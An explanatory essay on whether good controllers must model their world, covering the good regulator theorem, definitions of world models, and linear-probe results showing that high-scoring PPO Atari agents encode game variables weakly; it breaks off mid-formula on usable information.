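# High-performing reinforcement learning agents with weakly decodable environment state

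## The claim that good controllers model their world

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970 as a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. People usually know it by the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have since cited it as a proof that anything that controls its surroundings well, whether a brain, a robot or software, must have an internal model of them.

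Some software agents fit the claim that good controllers model their world poorly. They learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. They reach high scores, yet researchers who inspect their internals recover little of the environment's state. Other agents do well with no memory, with no observations, or by following a proxy for what matters. Whether any of these agents refutes the claim depends on what "model" means and on what Conant and Ashby proved, which is much weaker than the statement in their paper's title.

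### An agent that plays Pong

The Atari 2600 game Pong is a simple example. Two paddles at opposite edges of the screen move up and down to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The *agent* is the program that controls one of the paddles. At each step it receives an *observation*, here an image of 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses an action such as up or down. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In most modern agents, a neural network implements the policy. The first part of the network, the *encoder*, turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, called *features*, and the later layers turn the features into an action.

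The *state* is everything about the game that, together with the players' actions, determines what happens next. The console keeps it in 128 bytes of memory, which researchers can read but the agent never receives. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used commented source code to identify which byte holds which quantity in 22 Atari games. For Pong they labelled six quantities: the positions of the two paddles, the ball's two coordinates and the two scores. A single image does not capture the full state because it does not show which way the ball is moving.

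The reward in Pong depends only on points, so training does not directly reward the agent for representing the ball's position. If the agent's features encode that position anyway, either encoding it helped the agent win points or the features retained it along with the rest of the image.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, use three quantities. S is the state of the regulated system, which varies randomly with a fixed distribution. R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, given by a function Z = ψ(R, S). In the proof, a regulator is only a table of conditional probabilities p(R|S), which gives the chance of each action in each state. In Pong, S might be the point where the ball will arrive, R the paddle's move, and Z whether the ball is returned.

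Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as keeping variation in the outcome as small as possible. They measure variation by Shannon entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. Entropy works even when outcomes can be sorted into kinds but not put on a scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl, which is their example. But it does not depend on *which* outcome occurs. The explanatory essay *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) borrows the example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit with near certainty, which makes it an excellent regulator on this measure. A Pong player who loses every point also counts as an excellent regulator.

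The theorem concerns regulators that minimize H(Z). In the simplest of these, R is a deterministic function of S, so R = h(S) for some mapping h. "Simplest" here means only that the regulator has no unnecessary randomness.

Suppose that an optimal regulator, in some state s, sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Suppose also that z₁ is at least as probable as z₂ over all states. Taking r₁ slightly more often in s, and r₂ slightly less, moves an amount δ of probability from z₂ to z₁. As δ grows, the entropy of the outcomes changes at the rate log[(p(z₂) − δ) / (p(z₁) + δ)]. The fraction is below one, so the rate is negative and the entropy falls, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome. If it instead always takes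 one of those actions in each state, the outcomes stay the same and the table p(R|S) contains only zeros and ones, so it defines the function h.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". Each of the main words in their title is problematic.

In their comments on the proof, Conant and Ashby concede that equally successful regulators may exist which are not models, so "every" is too strong even by their own account. They set these regulators aside as unnecessarily complex. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the proof shows only that if a good regulator exists, then *some* good regulator is a function of S. He also doubts that the noise-free regulator is the simplest, since a device that responds without noise can take more work to design than one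 with some noise.

The term "model" is a bigger problem, because a constant function counts as one. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. S is the location of the hole and R is the angle. The simplest regulator fixes the angle at an arbitrary value, say 63 degrees. Regulation is perfect and R is a deterministic function of S, but the putter's angle contains no information about where the hole is.

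Then there is the matter of what the regulator has to go on. The proof makes R depend directly on S, so it presupposes a regulator with perfect access to the state, whereas a Pong agent gets pixels. John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) draws the awkward consequence that a device which merely copies S to its output would qualify as a model of S. In his reading the theorem establishes an equivalence. An optimal and noise-free regulator behaves *like* one that first works out the state and then acts on it, and nothing follows about whether it works out the state internally. (Wentworth goes on to add conditions under which a regulator does have to store a model, and later theorems take up the same task.)

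None of this did much harm to the paper's reputation. Conant and Ashby themselves concluded that the brain must model its environment, and Thobani lists psychologists and roboticists who rely on the theorem for similar claims, including one that brains need representations that can simulate possible futures. The Santa Fe Institute's collection of foundational papers in complexity science includes a modern commentary on the theorem, Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*.

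### Perfect regulation with half the state missing

A toy case shows that a regulator can control well even when the state cannot be fully read from its output. Let S take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and let Z be the remainder when S + R is divided by 2. The regulator outputs R = 0 when S is even and R = 1 when S is odd.

| S | R = S mod 2 | S + R | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
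| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Z is always 0, so H(Z) is zero and no regulator can do better. Yet S carries two bits of information and R carries only one. Knowing R narrows S to two values, so a guess at S is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time without R. R determines whether S is odd but gives no information about whether S is at least 2.

The regulator does not need the missing bit, because the task does not require it to distinguish 0 from 2. The example also illustrates both steps of the proof. If the regulator tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1 when S is 1, Z equals 1 an eighth of the time, which raises the entropy of Z from 0 to about 0.54 bits.

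If the regulator has four outputs instead of two, it can toss a coin between R = 0 and R = 2 when S is 0 and still hold Z at 0. Conant and Ashby exclude this kind of harmless complexity. The regulator R = S also holds Z at 0, since S + S is always even, and its output identifies S exactly. The output of R = S mod 2 reveals only half of the state, namely whether S is even or odd. Both regulators are deterministic functions of S, and both regulate perfectly. A perfect score in this task is therefore compatible with either level of readability, and the theorem does not determine which one a regulator will have.

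### Probes and their baselines

An encoder that produces 256 unlabelled numbers is harder to interpret than a regulator with a single output. To interpret the encoder, researchers use a *linear probe*, which is a linear classifier or regressor that they train on frozen features to predict a known variable of the environment.

Anand and colleagues, for example, built a procedure to compare ways of training encoders without any reward, but it applies equally to the encoder of a game-playing agent. They freeze the encoder, run it over frames from the game, and pair each frame's 256 features with the true value of a variable, such as the ball's height, from the console's memory. They then train a probe to predict that value from the features. A byte can hold 256 different values, so the probe computes 256 weighted sums of the features, one for each possible value, and predicts the value whose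 sum is largest. They train each probe on 35,000 frames and test it on 10,000, making sure that no frame appears in both sets. They also drop variables that hardly vary.

They report the result as an F1 score. For a given value of the variable, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct, and recall is the share of that value's true occurrences that the probe identifies. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and averaging it over values gives a score between 0 and 1. *Decodability* is how well a given kind of probe recovers a variable from given features, and it depends on the probe, layer, data and metric.

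The probes are linear because a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the ball's position from almost any features that preserve the image. Its success would then be due to the probe's computation rather than the encoder's.

A bare F1 score means little until one has something to set beside it. Anand and colleagues provide a floor, a ceiling and an important point in between, here on frames that an agent choosing at random had collected:

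| Baseline | How it works | F1, Pong | F1, mean of 22 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | always predicts the most common value in the training frames | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Untrained network | linear probe on an encoder with random weights | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Supervised encoder | encoder and probe train together on the true values | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The middle row shows that an untrained encoder still gets an average score of 0.44, perhaps, as Anand and colleagues suggest, because the convolutional architecture (layers of small filters that slide over the image) is itself well suited to pictures. The untrained score also varies by game. It reaches 0.75 in Hero, so an agent whose features scored 0.5 there would be doing worse than the untrained network, while the same 0.5 in Pong would be almost three times the untrained score. The *random-network baseline*, the score from an encoder of the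 same architecture with random weights, is therefore a better comparison than the majority class for judging what training has added.

The supervised encoder gives a practical but not strict ceiling. In Bowling, one of the encoders that Anand and colleagues trained without labels scored 0.96, while the supervised encoder scored 0.95. The ceiling is useful mainly because it shows which variables are hard to decode even with supervised training. The supervised score averages only 0.66 for small objects such as balls and missiles, compared with 0.91 for scores, clocks and similar displays. The ball, the most important object in Pong, is in the harder category. A score well below the ceiling can still have causes other than missing information.

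### A definition of "world model"

Suppose that a probe does find the ball. Whether the agent then has a *world model* is partly a question of definition, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, have given a careful one that builds on probing. Let w be a state of the world. An observation function α turns w into the network's input, the first part of the network f turns the input into internal activations, and a function g reads something off those activations. The activations contain a world model if

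g(f(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world, and where both g and φ belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher has chosen beforehand. In practice the equation need only hold approximately. For the Pong agent, w is the content of the console's memory, α draws the image, f is the encoder, g is a linear probe and φ(w) is the height of the ball.

This definition alone admits trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A model does not count as "learned" if an equally simple function could read the ball's height straight from the pixels, because the encoder then adds nothing. It is not "emergent" if an equally simple function could read the height from the network's output, because the task then more or less forced the network to represent it. It is "causal" only if it affects what the network does. Li and colleagues give the example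 of a network that predicts the next character in Amazon reviews. Earlier researchers had found one neuron in it that tracked the writer's sentiment, and they showed that fixing this neuron at zero made the network write negative text, while fixing it at one made the text positive.

Under this definition, good behaviour alone does not count as having a world model. A program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. However, the network only has to represent the current state, not simulate the results of actions.

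Conant and Ashby's sense of "model" does not pass this test. Their R *is* the regulator's output, so whatever R reveals about S is available from the output, and the condition of emergence fails. Li and colleagues add that the 1970 theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in practice. Thobani instead requires a model to make predictions about its target that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, gives a more permissive definition, in which a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest possible description of the world. An experiment can easily find a model in one of these senses but not in another.

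### Four claims under one name

The claim that good controllers model their world can mean any of four things, and evidence against one often doesn't count against the others.

The *full-state claim* is that a competent controller's internals encode the environment's whole state. The parity regulator refutes this as a universal rule, because it is a competent controller that lacks part of the state. It is still unknown how much of the state trained agents fail to encode in practice. The relevant evidence is an agent that scores highly on a game even though a probe decodes some state variables poorly from its internals, when the same kind of probe can decode those variables from a supervised encoder.

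Measurements of that sort cannot test the *interpretation claim*, which is that an observer can consistently describe any successful controller as holding and updating beliefs about its environment. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of it for deterministic systems in discrete time in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They define an agent as a machine with an internal state, a rule for acting and a rule for updating the state on each input. It is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set of acceptable situations, each a joint state of agent and environment, that the pair never leaves once inside. Beliefs are sets of possibilities. In the parity example, an observer could take an output of 0 to express the belief that S is 0 or 2, and could credit the golfer's fixed putter with the belief that the hole might be anywhere. Virgo and colleagues stress that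 the observer imposes these beliefs from outside and that the model may be trivial, which is how they reconcile their theorem with the many artificial creatures that manage their tasks with no apparent model. Only a mistake in the proof, or a successful controller that falls outside their definitions, would count against the claim, so it gives little basis for predicting what a probe will find.

The *many-goals claim* concerns dynamics, meaning what follows from each action in each state. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) claim that an agent which does well on a wide enough set of goals carries a recoverable world model. They define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Their agents take a goal as part of their input, and "does well" means meeting a *regret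 bound*, a limit on how far the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible chance. Refuting the claim would require an agent that meets the bound across the whole set of goals but whose policy does not determine the dynamics to the promised accuracy. A Pong agent trained only to win points does not meet that requirement. Probing an agent's activations would not test the claim either, because Richens and colleagues recover the model only from the choices the policy makes when given different goals.

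Most of the argument about trained agents concerns the *task-relevant claim* that a competent controller's internals encode the distinctions between states that its task requires. The parity regulator has to separate odd from even but can treat 0 and 2 as the same. A Pong agent has to respond to where the ball will arrive but can usually ignore the score, so features that omit the score are not evidence against the claim.

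If an agent's only route from image to action runs through its encoder, the features must contain, in some form, every distinction that the agent's success depends on. When two images call for different moves and the encoder produces identical features for both, the later layers cannot tell them apart, and the agent will go wrong in at least one of the two cases. A low probe score for the ball therefore has two possible explanations. The information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract, or the agent may not have needed the ball's position to achieve its score, in which case the researcher was wrong to list it as a requirement of the task. The claim as people usually intend it names the ball in advance as something any good player must track. A convincing case against that version would require a competent agent, stronger probes that also fail, and an experiment in which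 someone moves the ball and the agent plays on as before.

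## Atari agents that encode game variables worse than an untrained network

The closest published example is a one-paragraph appendix to a 2019 paper by Anand and colleagues on encoders that learn without reward. They also probed encoders that had learned 22 Atari games from the score. The features of those encoders gave an average F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an encoder of the same design with random weights. One of the agents won at Pong 21–0, yet its features gave an F1 of 0.09. The agents were competent, but Anand and colleagues did not try stronger probes or move the ball to see how the agent would respond.

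### What the probes had to find

Anand and colleagues collected frames from two kinds of player. One chose its actions at random, and its games supplied the baselines in the previous section. The other was a trained agent that took a random action a fifth of the time so that its games would vary. The untrained encoder averages 0.44 on the random player's frames and 0.38 on the trained agent's. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, its score falls from 0.51 to 0.34. Scores are therefore comparable only within one set of frames, and all the scores below come from the trained agent's frames unless otherwise noted.

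The labels cover only what Anand and colleagues could identify and verify in the console's memory, a little over 300 variables in all, from five in Q*bert to about forty in Asteroids. They released these labels as the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, or AtariARI, and sorted them into five categories:

| Category | Labels | Examples | F1, untrained | F1, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the player's figure | 39 | the player's paddle in Pong | 0.34 | 0.83 |
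| Position of small objects | 27 | the ball in Pong, the torpedo in Seaquest | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Position of other objects | 124 | the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Displays | 49 | score, clock, remaining lives | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Miscellaneous | 70 | whether each brick in Breakout still stands | 0.53 | 0.83 |

A game's F1 score is the average over its categories of variables, not over the individual variables. In Breakout, 31 of the 35 labels concern bricks and similar details, but together they count no more than the single label for the paddle. Pong's six labels include no velocities, so even successful probes test only part of the state.

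All the encoders use the same architecture, adapted from an early Atari agent to take full-size frames, so differences in score between two encoders come from their weights.

### An encoder trained to match frames

The 0.09 for Pong is meaningful because an encoder of the same design can score higher when trained with Spatiotemporal Deep InfoMax (ST-DIM), the paper's main subject, which uses neither labels nor rewards. The encoder learns by solving a matching task on pairs of consecutive frames, x_t and x_{t+1}, in batches of 64.

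The encoder first turns each frame into its vector of 256 features, φ(x). On the way there, an intermediate layer produces a grid of smaller vectors φ_{m,n}(x), one for each position (m, n), and each of these depends on a patch about a sixteenth the size of the frame. ST-DIM then computes a score for how well a whole frame goes with one patch of the frame after it:

g_{m,n}(x_t, x_{t+1}) = φ(x_t)ᵀ W φ_{m,n}(x_{t+1}),

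where W is a matrix that the method learns together with the encoder. It computes the same score for the patch at that position in the other frames of the batch, which come from other moments, and the loss is

−log [ exp g_{m,n}(x_t, x_{t+1}) / Σ exp g_{m,n}(x_t, x*) ],

where x* runs over all the candidates, the true one included. With 64 candidates and no idea which is right, the encoder gives each a probability of 1/64 and the loss is log 64, or about 4.16. It approaches zero as the score of the true patch pulls away from the rest. A second loss works the same way but matches patch to patch, with φ_{m,n}(x_t) in place of the whole frame's features. Training lowers the sum of both over all positions and pairs, which raises a lower bound on the mutual information between consecutive frames, meaning the amount that the features of one reveal about the other.

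The unchanging background doesn't help with this puzzle, because it looks the same in every candidate. Whatever moves or changes, such as a ball about to enter the patch, distinguishes the right candidate from the others. When a network learns by predicting every pixel of the next frame, leaving out a ball a few pixels wide barely increases its error. In ST-DIM, the same ball can determine whether a patch matches. On small objects, ST-DIM scores 0.41, compared with 0.27 for the pixel predictor and 0.13 for the untrained encoder.

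ST-DIM averages 0.62 over all games and reaches 0.79 in Pong, so an encoder with 256 features has ample capacity to represent Pong's variables in linearly readable form. The comparison favours ST-DIM somewhat. Its scoring function is linear in each of the two feature vectors, and Anand and colleagues chose it partly because this pushes the encoder towards linearly usable features, which are also what their probes measure.

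Even without reward, an encoder can omit information that its training objective doesn't require. Boxing is the clearest example, because its clock changes steadily and an encoder can identify the right moment from the clock while ignoring the fight. Contrastive predictive coding, an older matching method, did this on the random player's frames. Its features scored 0.79 for the clock and 0.04 for the vertical position of either boxer. ST-DIM, which has to match every patch, scored 0.92 for the clock and a little under 0.4 for those positions.

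### How reward shapes an encoder

The agents that Anand and colleagues probed in the appendix learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. A PPO agent outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of how much reward is still to come. In these agents, each output comes from a single linear layer on top of the 256 features.

The agent plays for a stretch with its current weights. For each action it took, the algorithm then works out the *advantage* A, which is how much more reward followed than the agent had estimated. If A is positive, the algorithm changes the weights to make that action more probable in that situation, and if A is negative, less probable. Large changes based on a short stretch of play can ruin a policy, so PPO limits them. With r as the new probability of the action divided by the old one, it maximizes

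min( rA, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A ),

where "clip" cuts r off at the two limits and c is a small number such as 0.1. Suppose an action had probability 0.20 and turned out well. Raising the probability to 0.22 increases the objective, but going beyond 0.22 gains nothing more. The reward estimate trains alongside, and after a few passes the agent discards the data and plays again.

PPO trains the encoder only through two outputs, the choice of action and the estimate of reward. If storing the opponent's score in readable form improves neither, PPO does not train the encoder to store it that way. However, only a linear layer separates the features from the action, so the encoder must do nearly all the computation that turns a picture into a move.

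### The scores of the reward-trained agents

The table sets the agents' features beside the baselines for five games. The last two rows give averages.

| Game | Agent's game score | Majority class | Untrained | PPO agent | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
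| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mean of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Mean of 17 games with a positive score | | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Anand and colleagues report the PPO features separately from ST-DIM and the supervised encoder. Both sets of results have the same majority-class and untrained scores for each game, except for a difference of 0.01 in Ms. Pac-Man, so they almost certainly come from the same frames.

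In Pong the agent reaches the maximum score, yet its features are no more decodable than those of a random network. "Worse than an untrained network" slightly overstates this result, since the agent's average F1 of 0.09 and the random network's 0.10 are practically equal and both close to zero. The comparison with ST-DIM's 0.79 is much more informative. The appendix has no separate figure for the ball, but the average limits what that figure could be. Pong's labels fall into four categories and F1 cannot be negative, so the agent scored at most 0.38 in any category. F1 also cannot exceed 1, so the supervised encoder, which averaged 0.87, scored at least 0.46 in every category. The agent therefore scored below the supervised encoder in every category, including the ball.

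The same arithmetic applies to Boxing, in which two boxers seen from above score by landing punches. Its seven labels are the clock, the two scores and two coordinates for each boxer. They fall into three categories, so the agent's 0.12 means that every category is below 0.38, while the supervised encoder must have reached at least 0.59 in each. The agent outscores its opponent by 93 points, which would seem to require the positions of both boxers, but a linear probe recovers neither boxer's coordinates well from the agent's features.

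The Breakout result is less clear. Its four scores average 0.23 and so sum to 0.92, which could mean that the features encode the paddle almost perfectly and everything else hardly at all, or that they encode everything weakly. An agent could score 580 without tracking exactly which bricks are still standing.

These results are strong evidence against the full-state claim if "encode" means that a linear probe can read the variable. Pong has six labelled variables, the encoder has room for all of them, and the agent wins every point without making them readable in this way. The results are weaker evidence against the task-relevant claim. The ball is the most obvious task-relevant variable, and it scores low, but the agent may encode the ball's position in a form that a linear probe misses. The results don't bear on the interpretation claim or the many-goals claim, neither of which implies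 anything about linear probes.

### Leaving out the agents that could not play

Five of the 22 agents failed at their games, so they provide no evidence about competent controllers. The agents for Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture earned nothing, the agent for Private Eye averaged −10, and the one for Tennis averaged −4.3. The average over all games includes these five, and they account for some of the largest gaps between the untrained encoder and the trained agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to make a long sequence of precise moves before the first reward, the untrained encoder scores 0.68 and the agent 0.07, which is worse than always guessing the majority class. In Private Eye, the untrained encoder scores 0.71 and the agent 0.31.

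The untrained encoder outscores the agent by an average of 0.115 across all 22 games, and by 0.09 when the five failures are excluded. The change is small because those five include Tennis, the only game in which the agent's features score higher, by 0.41. In the remaining 17 games, the untrained encoder scores higher in 16 and ties in Asteroids, at 0.31 each. If training had no systematic effect and each untied game were a coin toss, the untrained encoder would score higher in all 16 about once in 65,000 tries. In Pong, Boxing and Breakout alone, where the agents clearly play well, the average gap is 0.10.

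The pattern does not depend on the games where the agent's skill is doubtful. A positive score is a low bar. Anand and colleagues give no human scores for comparison, and 1,620 points in Seaquest or 30 in Bowling don't necessarily mean skilled play.

The agents' features do carry some information about the game variables. They score above a baseline that always predicts the majority class in all 17 games, averaging 0.26 against 0.10. In Q*bert they come close to the untrained encoder, at 0.34 against 0.36. Encoders trained without reward can also score below an untrained one. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct frames, matches the untrained encoder's average of 0.38 but scores only 0.02 in Freeway, where the untrained encoder scores 0.36. Even ST-DIM scores slightly below the untrained encoder in River Raid.

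The Tennis agent loses its matches, yet its features score 0.66, the highest of all 22 agents and above the supervised encoder's 0.61. The supervised encoder scored 0.81 on the random player's frames from the same game, so something about the agent's frames makes them hard to learn from, though apparently not for the agent's own encoder. Anand and colleagues offer no explanation for this odd result.

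### What the appendix leaves open

Anand and colleagues call the appendix a first attempt and its results "preliminary", and they ask for a thorough investigation with other policies and models, though they note that two earlier groups had argued that agents of this type have trouble encoding high-level state. The appendix gives one number per game, with no spread over repeated training runs and no breakdown by category for the agents' features. The results date from 2019 and cover one algorithm with a small network, so they are little guide to how the larger agents built since then would score.

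The training length is given as both 50 million timesteps and 50 million frames. Each action lasts four frames in this set-up, so the two readings could differ by a factor of four. This matters little if the probed encoders came from the agents with the listed scores, which the description suggests but does not explicitly state.

Frame stacking may also complicate the comparison. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) describes the usual input to Atari agents as the four most recent frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Anand and colleagues list "Frame Stacking: None" among their settings but do not say whether this also applied when the agents learned to play. If it did, the Pong agent won every point without ever seeing the ball's direction, which would be remarkable. If it did not, the agent's encoder took in four frames while the untrained encoder took in one, so the two are not strictly comparable.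 Stacking alone does not seem to explain the 0.09, because a single frame already shows the positions and scores that the probes had to find.

### Later work with the same labels

In the seven years since the 2019 paper's appendix, no one appears to have published another measurement of AtariARI variables in encoders that learned Atari games from reward. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still cite the 2019 paper when they describe probing for true state in Atari.

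Other researchers have used the labels, but on encoders that learn without reward. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, reran ST-DIM on 20 games with frames from a random player. They got an average F1 of 0.70, close to the original 0.68, and matched the original 0.81 in Pong. *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (2023) covers 19 games in the same way. The measurement method therefore gives stable results when other researchers use it, but no one has checked the result for PPO agents in this way.

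Several groups switched to probes that need no labels from the console's memory, perhaps partly for convenience. *Pretraining the Vision Transformer using self-supervised methods* (2022) avoids AtariARI because the benchmark covers only 22 of 62 games and requires full-size frames, which ordinary agents do not use. The probes in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023), for instance, predict whether a reward is coming and which action an expert would take.

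There is also some evidence that such probes are a better guide to play. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares probe scores for a set of encoders trained without reward to how well agents later played using those encoders. On four games, the ranking by AtariARI F1 had a correlation of 0.527 with the ranking by performance, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The p-value was 0.058, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The correlation for a reward probe was 0.782. Readable game variables seem to be associated with good play to some degree, but four games is a small sample.

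Recent probing work on the same games has looked at different networks. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports that linear probes explain 97 and 98 per cent of the variance in the ball's position in Pong for IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate the game. These figures can't be converted to F1 scores for a 256-way classifier, which give no credit for near misses. More importantly, a simulator needs the ball's position to draw it correctly, whereas a player only needs enough information to hit it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, probed the encoders of reward-seeking agents for physical state, but in simulated robot tasks, and the encoders also learned to predict future observations or features. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025)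 outlines how one might probe a reward-trained Breakout agent but does not run the experiment.

### Expert Pong with an untrained encoder

Experiments with frozen random encoders help show how strong a baseline an untrained network is. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave PPO agents an encoder with fixed random weights and trained only the layers after it. The follow-up, *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026), reports that five such agents reached final Pong scores between +16 and +20, on a scale from −21 to +21. Norton also trained three agents of this kind on Breakout. Their scores ranged from 221 to 351, with the middle one at 303, while an agent that trained its encoder too reached 388. However, the Pong agents learned slowly, needing at least 8.9 times as many steps as an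 agent with a trained encoder to reach an average score of zero.

Random features therefore retain enough of the picture for near-perfect Pong. This does not show that features on which a linear probe fails can support expert play, because the untrained encoder that scored an F1 of 0.10 in Pong differs from Norton's. It used one frame and 256 features, while Norton's used four stacked frames and 3,136 features. Norton also put several trained layers after the encoder, where the PPO agents of 2019 had only one. Norton did not try a linear probe, which might have decoded the ball's position easily from twelve times as many features.

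The experiments also show that an agent may use very little of the encoder's output. In one agent that scored +18.4, only seven of the first trained layer's 64 units were active. When Norton silenced the other 57, the score barely changed, but silencing the seven reduced it to −21. The agent is unlikely to have memorised a sequence of moves, because during training the game came to repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time. Seven units could still encode all six of Pong's labelled variables, but another agent finished at +18.8 with only three active units, too few for a linear probe to fully recover six independently varying quantities.

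Norton first treated the number of active units as a measure of a game's complexity, but withdrew that interpretation in the follow-up. Subtracting the average screen from every frame raised the number in Pong from 3–6 to 59–63, although the game and the random encoders were the same. A low count therefore does not show how many quantities a player must track in Pong. Still, a player can score close to the maximum with only a few active units, even when the encoder that feeds them outputs thousands of values.

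## What a low probe score does and does not show

The 2019 PPO encoders had lower probe scores than untrained ones, even in games that the agents played well. The design of the agents' networks may explain this, in which case the low scores don't mean that training destroyed information the agents needed to play.

### Why training can lower the score

An untrained encoder is a fixed random function of the image. Each of its 256 features mixes many pixels, but two frames with the ball in different places almost always give different features, and a linear probe can often undo part of the mixing. The encoder does not favor the variables that matter for play over the others.

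Reward reaches the encoder only through the two linear layers that read its features φ:

action scores = Wφ + b, reward estimate = u·φ + c.

With six possible actions, the policy and value outputs depend on seven weighted sums of the 256 features. The training signal reaches the encoder through the same weights, so the gradient with respect to φ is always a linear combination of u and the six rows of W. At any moment, it therefore lies in a subspace of at most seven dimensions. Changing the features in the remaining dimensions affects neither output, so PPO does not train the encoder to preserve information there. The encoder's weights still change during training, which may erase information that a probe could once read in those dimensions.

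*No Representation, No Trust* (2024) provides some evidence of this kind of erosion. It reports that the representations of PPO agents deteriorate throughout training until they collapse. Representation quality is linked to performance mainly around the collapse, so an agent might play well for a long time while its features deteriorate. No one has checked whether this happened in the 2019 agents.

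An encoder can also represent what the task requires as a quantity that is not among the probe's labels. Suppose that a Pong agent's features contain only d, the ball's height minus the paddle's height. If the ball and paddle move independently over the same range, a regression on d explains half of the variance in the ball's height (an R² of 0.5). But a good agent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so d stays near zero wherever the ball is and explains almost none of the variance. The agent would then fail a probe for the ball's position, although a probe for d would succeed. The low score would be evidence against the full-state claim but not against the task-relevant claim.

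### Absent information and unreachable information

The *data processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, limits what any encoder can contain. For a state S, an image X and features φ(X),

I(S; φ(X)) ≤ I(S; X),

where I is mutual information, measured in bits. Processing an image cannot add information about the game. The inequality holds for random, reward-trained and supervised encoders alike, and it gives no indication of how much any of them loses.

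A probe doesn't measure that loss either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that it yields only a lower bound:

I(S; φ(X)) ≥ H(S) − H_q(S | φ(X)),

where H(S) is the initial uncertainty about S and H_q is the probe's average log loss, the penalty for giving the true value a low probability. A probe that predicts well on new frames proves that the information is present. When a probe predicts badly, the information may be absent, or the bound may simply be loose.

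A probe's lower bound on the information in the features can be zero even when the features fully determine the state. Suppose an encoder has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the ball is in the upper half of the screen exactly when the two differ. The features then carry one bit of information about the ball's half. A linear probe that minimizes log loss ignores both features and gives each half a probability of 50 per cent, so its bound is zero. A probe with a small hidden layer gets every case right.

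Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. They also argue that if no two sentences give a language model the same internal vectors, the vectors identify the sentence and therefore contain all the information about its grammar that the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to Atari, because the number of frames is finite and two different frames will rarely have exactly the same 256 real-valued features. If we ignore rounding in computer arithmetic, as the argument does, features with a probe F1 of 0.09 may contain as much information about the ball as the image. Mutual information is therefore little help in telling a good encoder from a bad one.

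Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does tell them apart. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. They fix a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use and define *usable information* as

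I_V(φ → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | φ),

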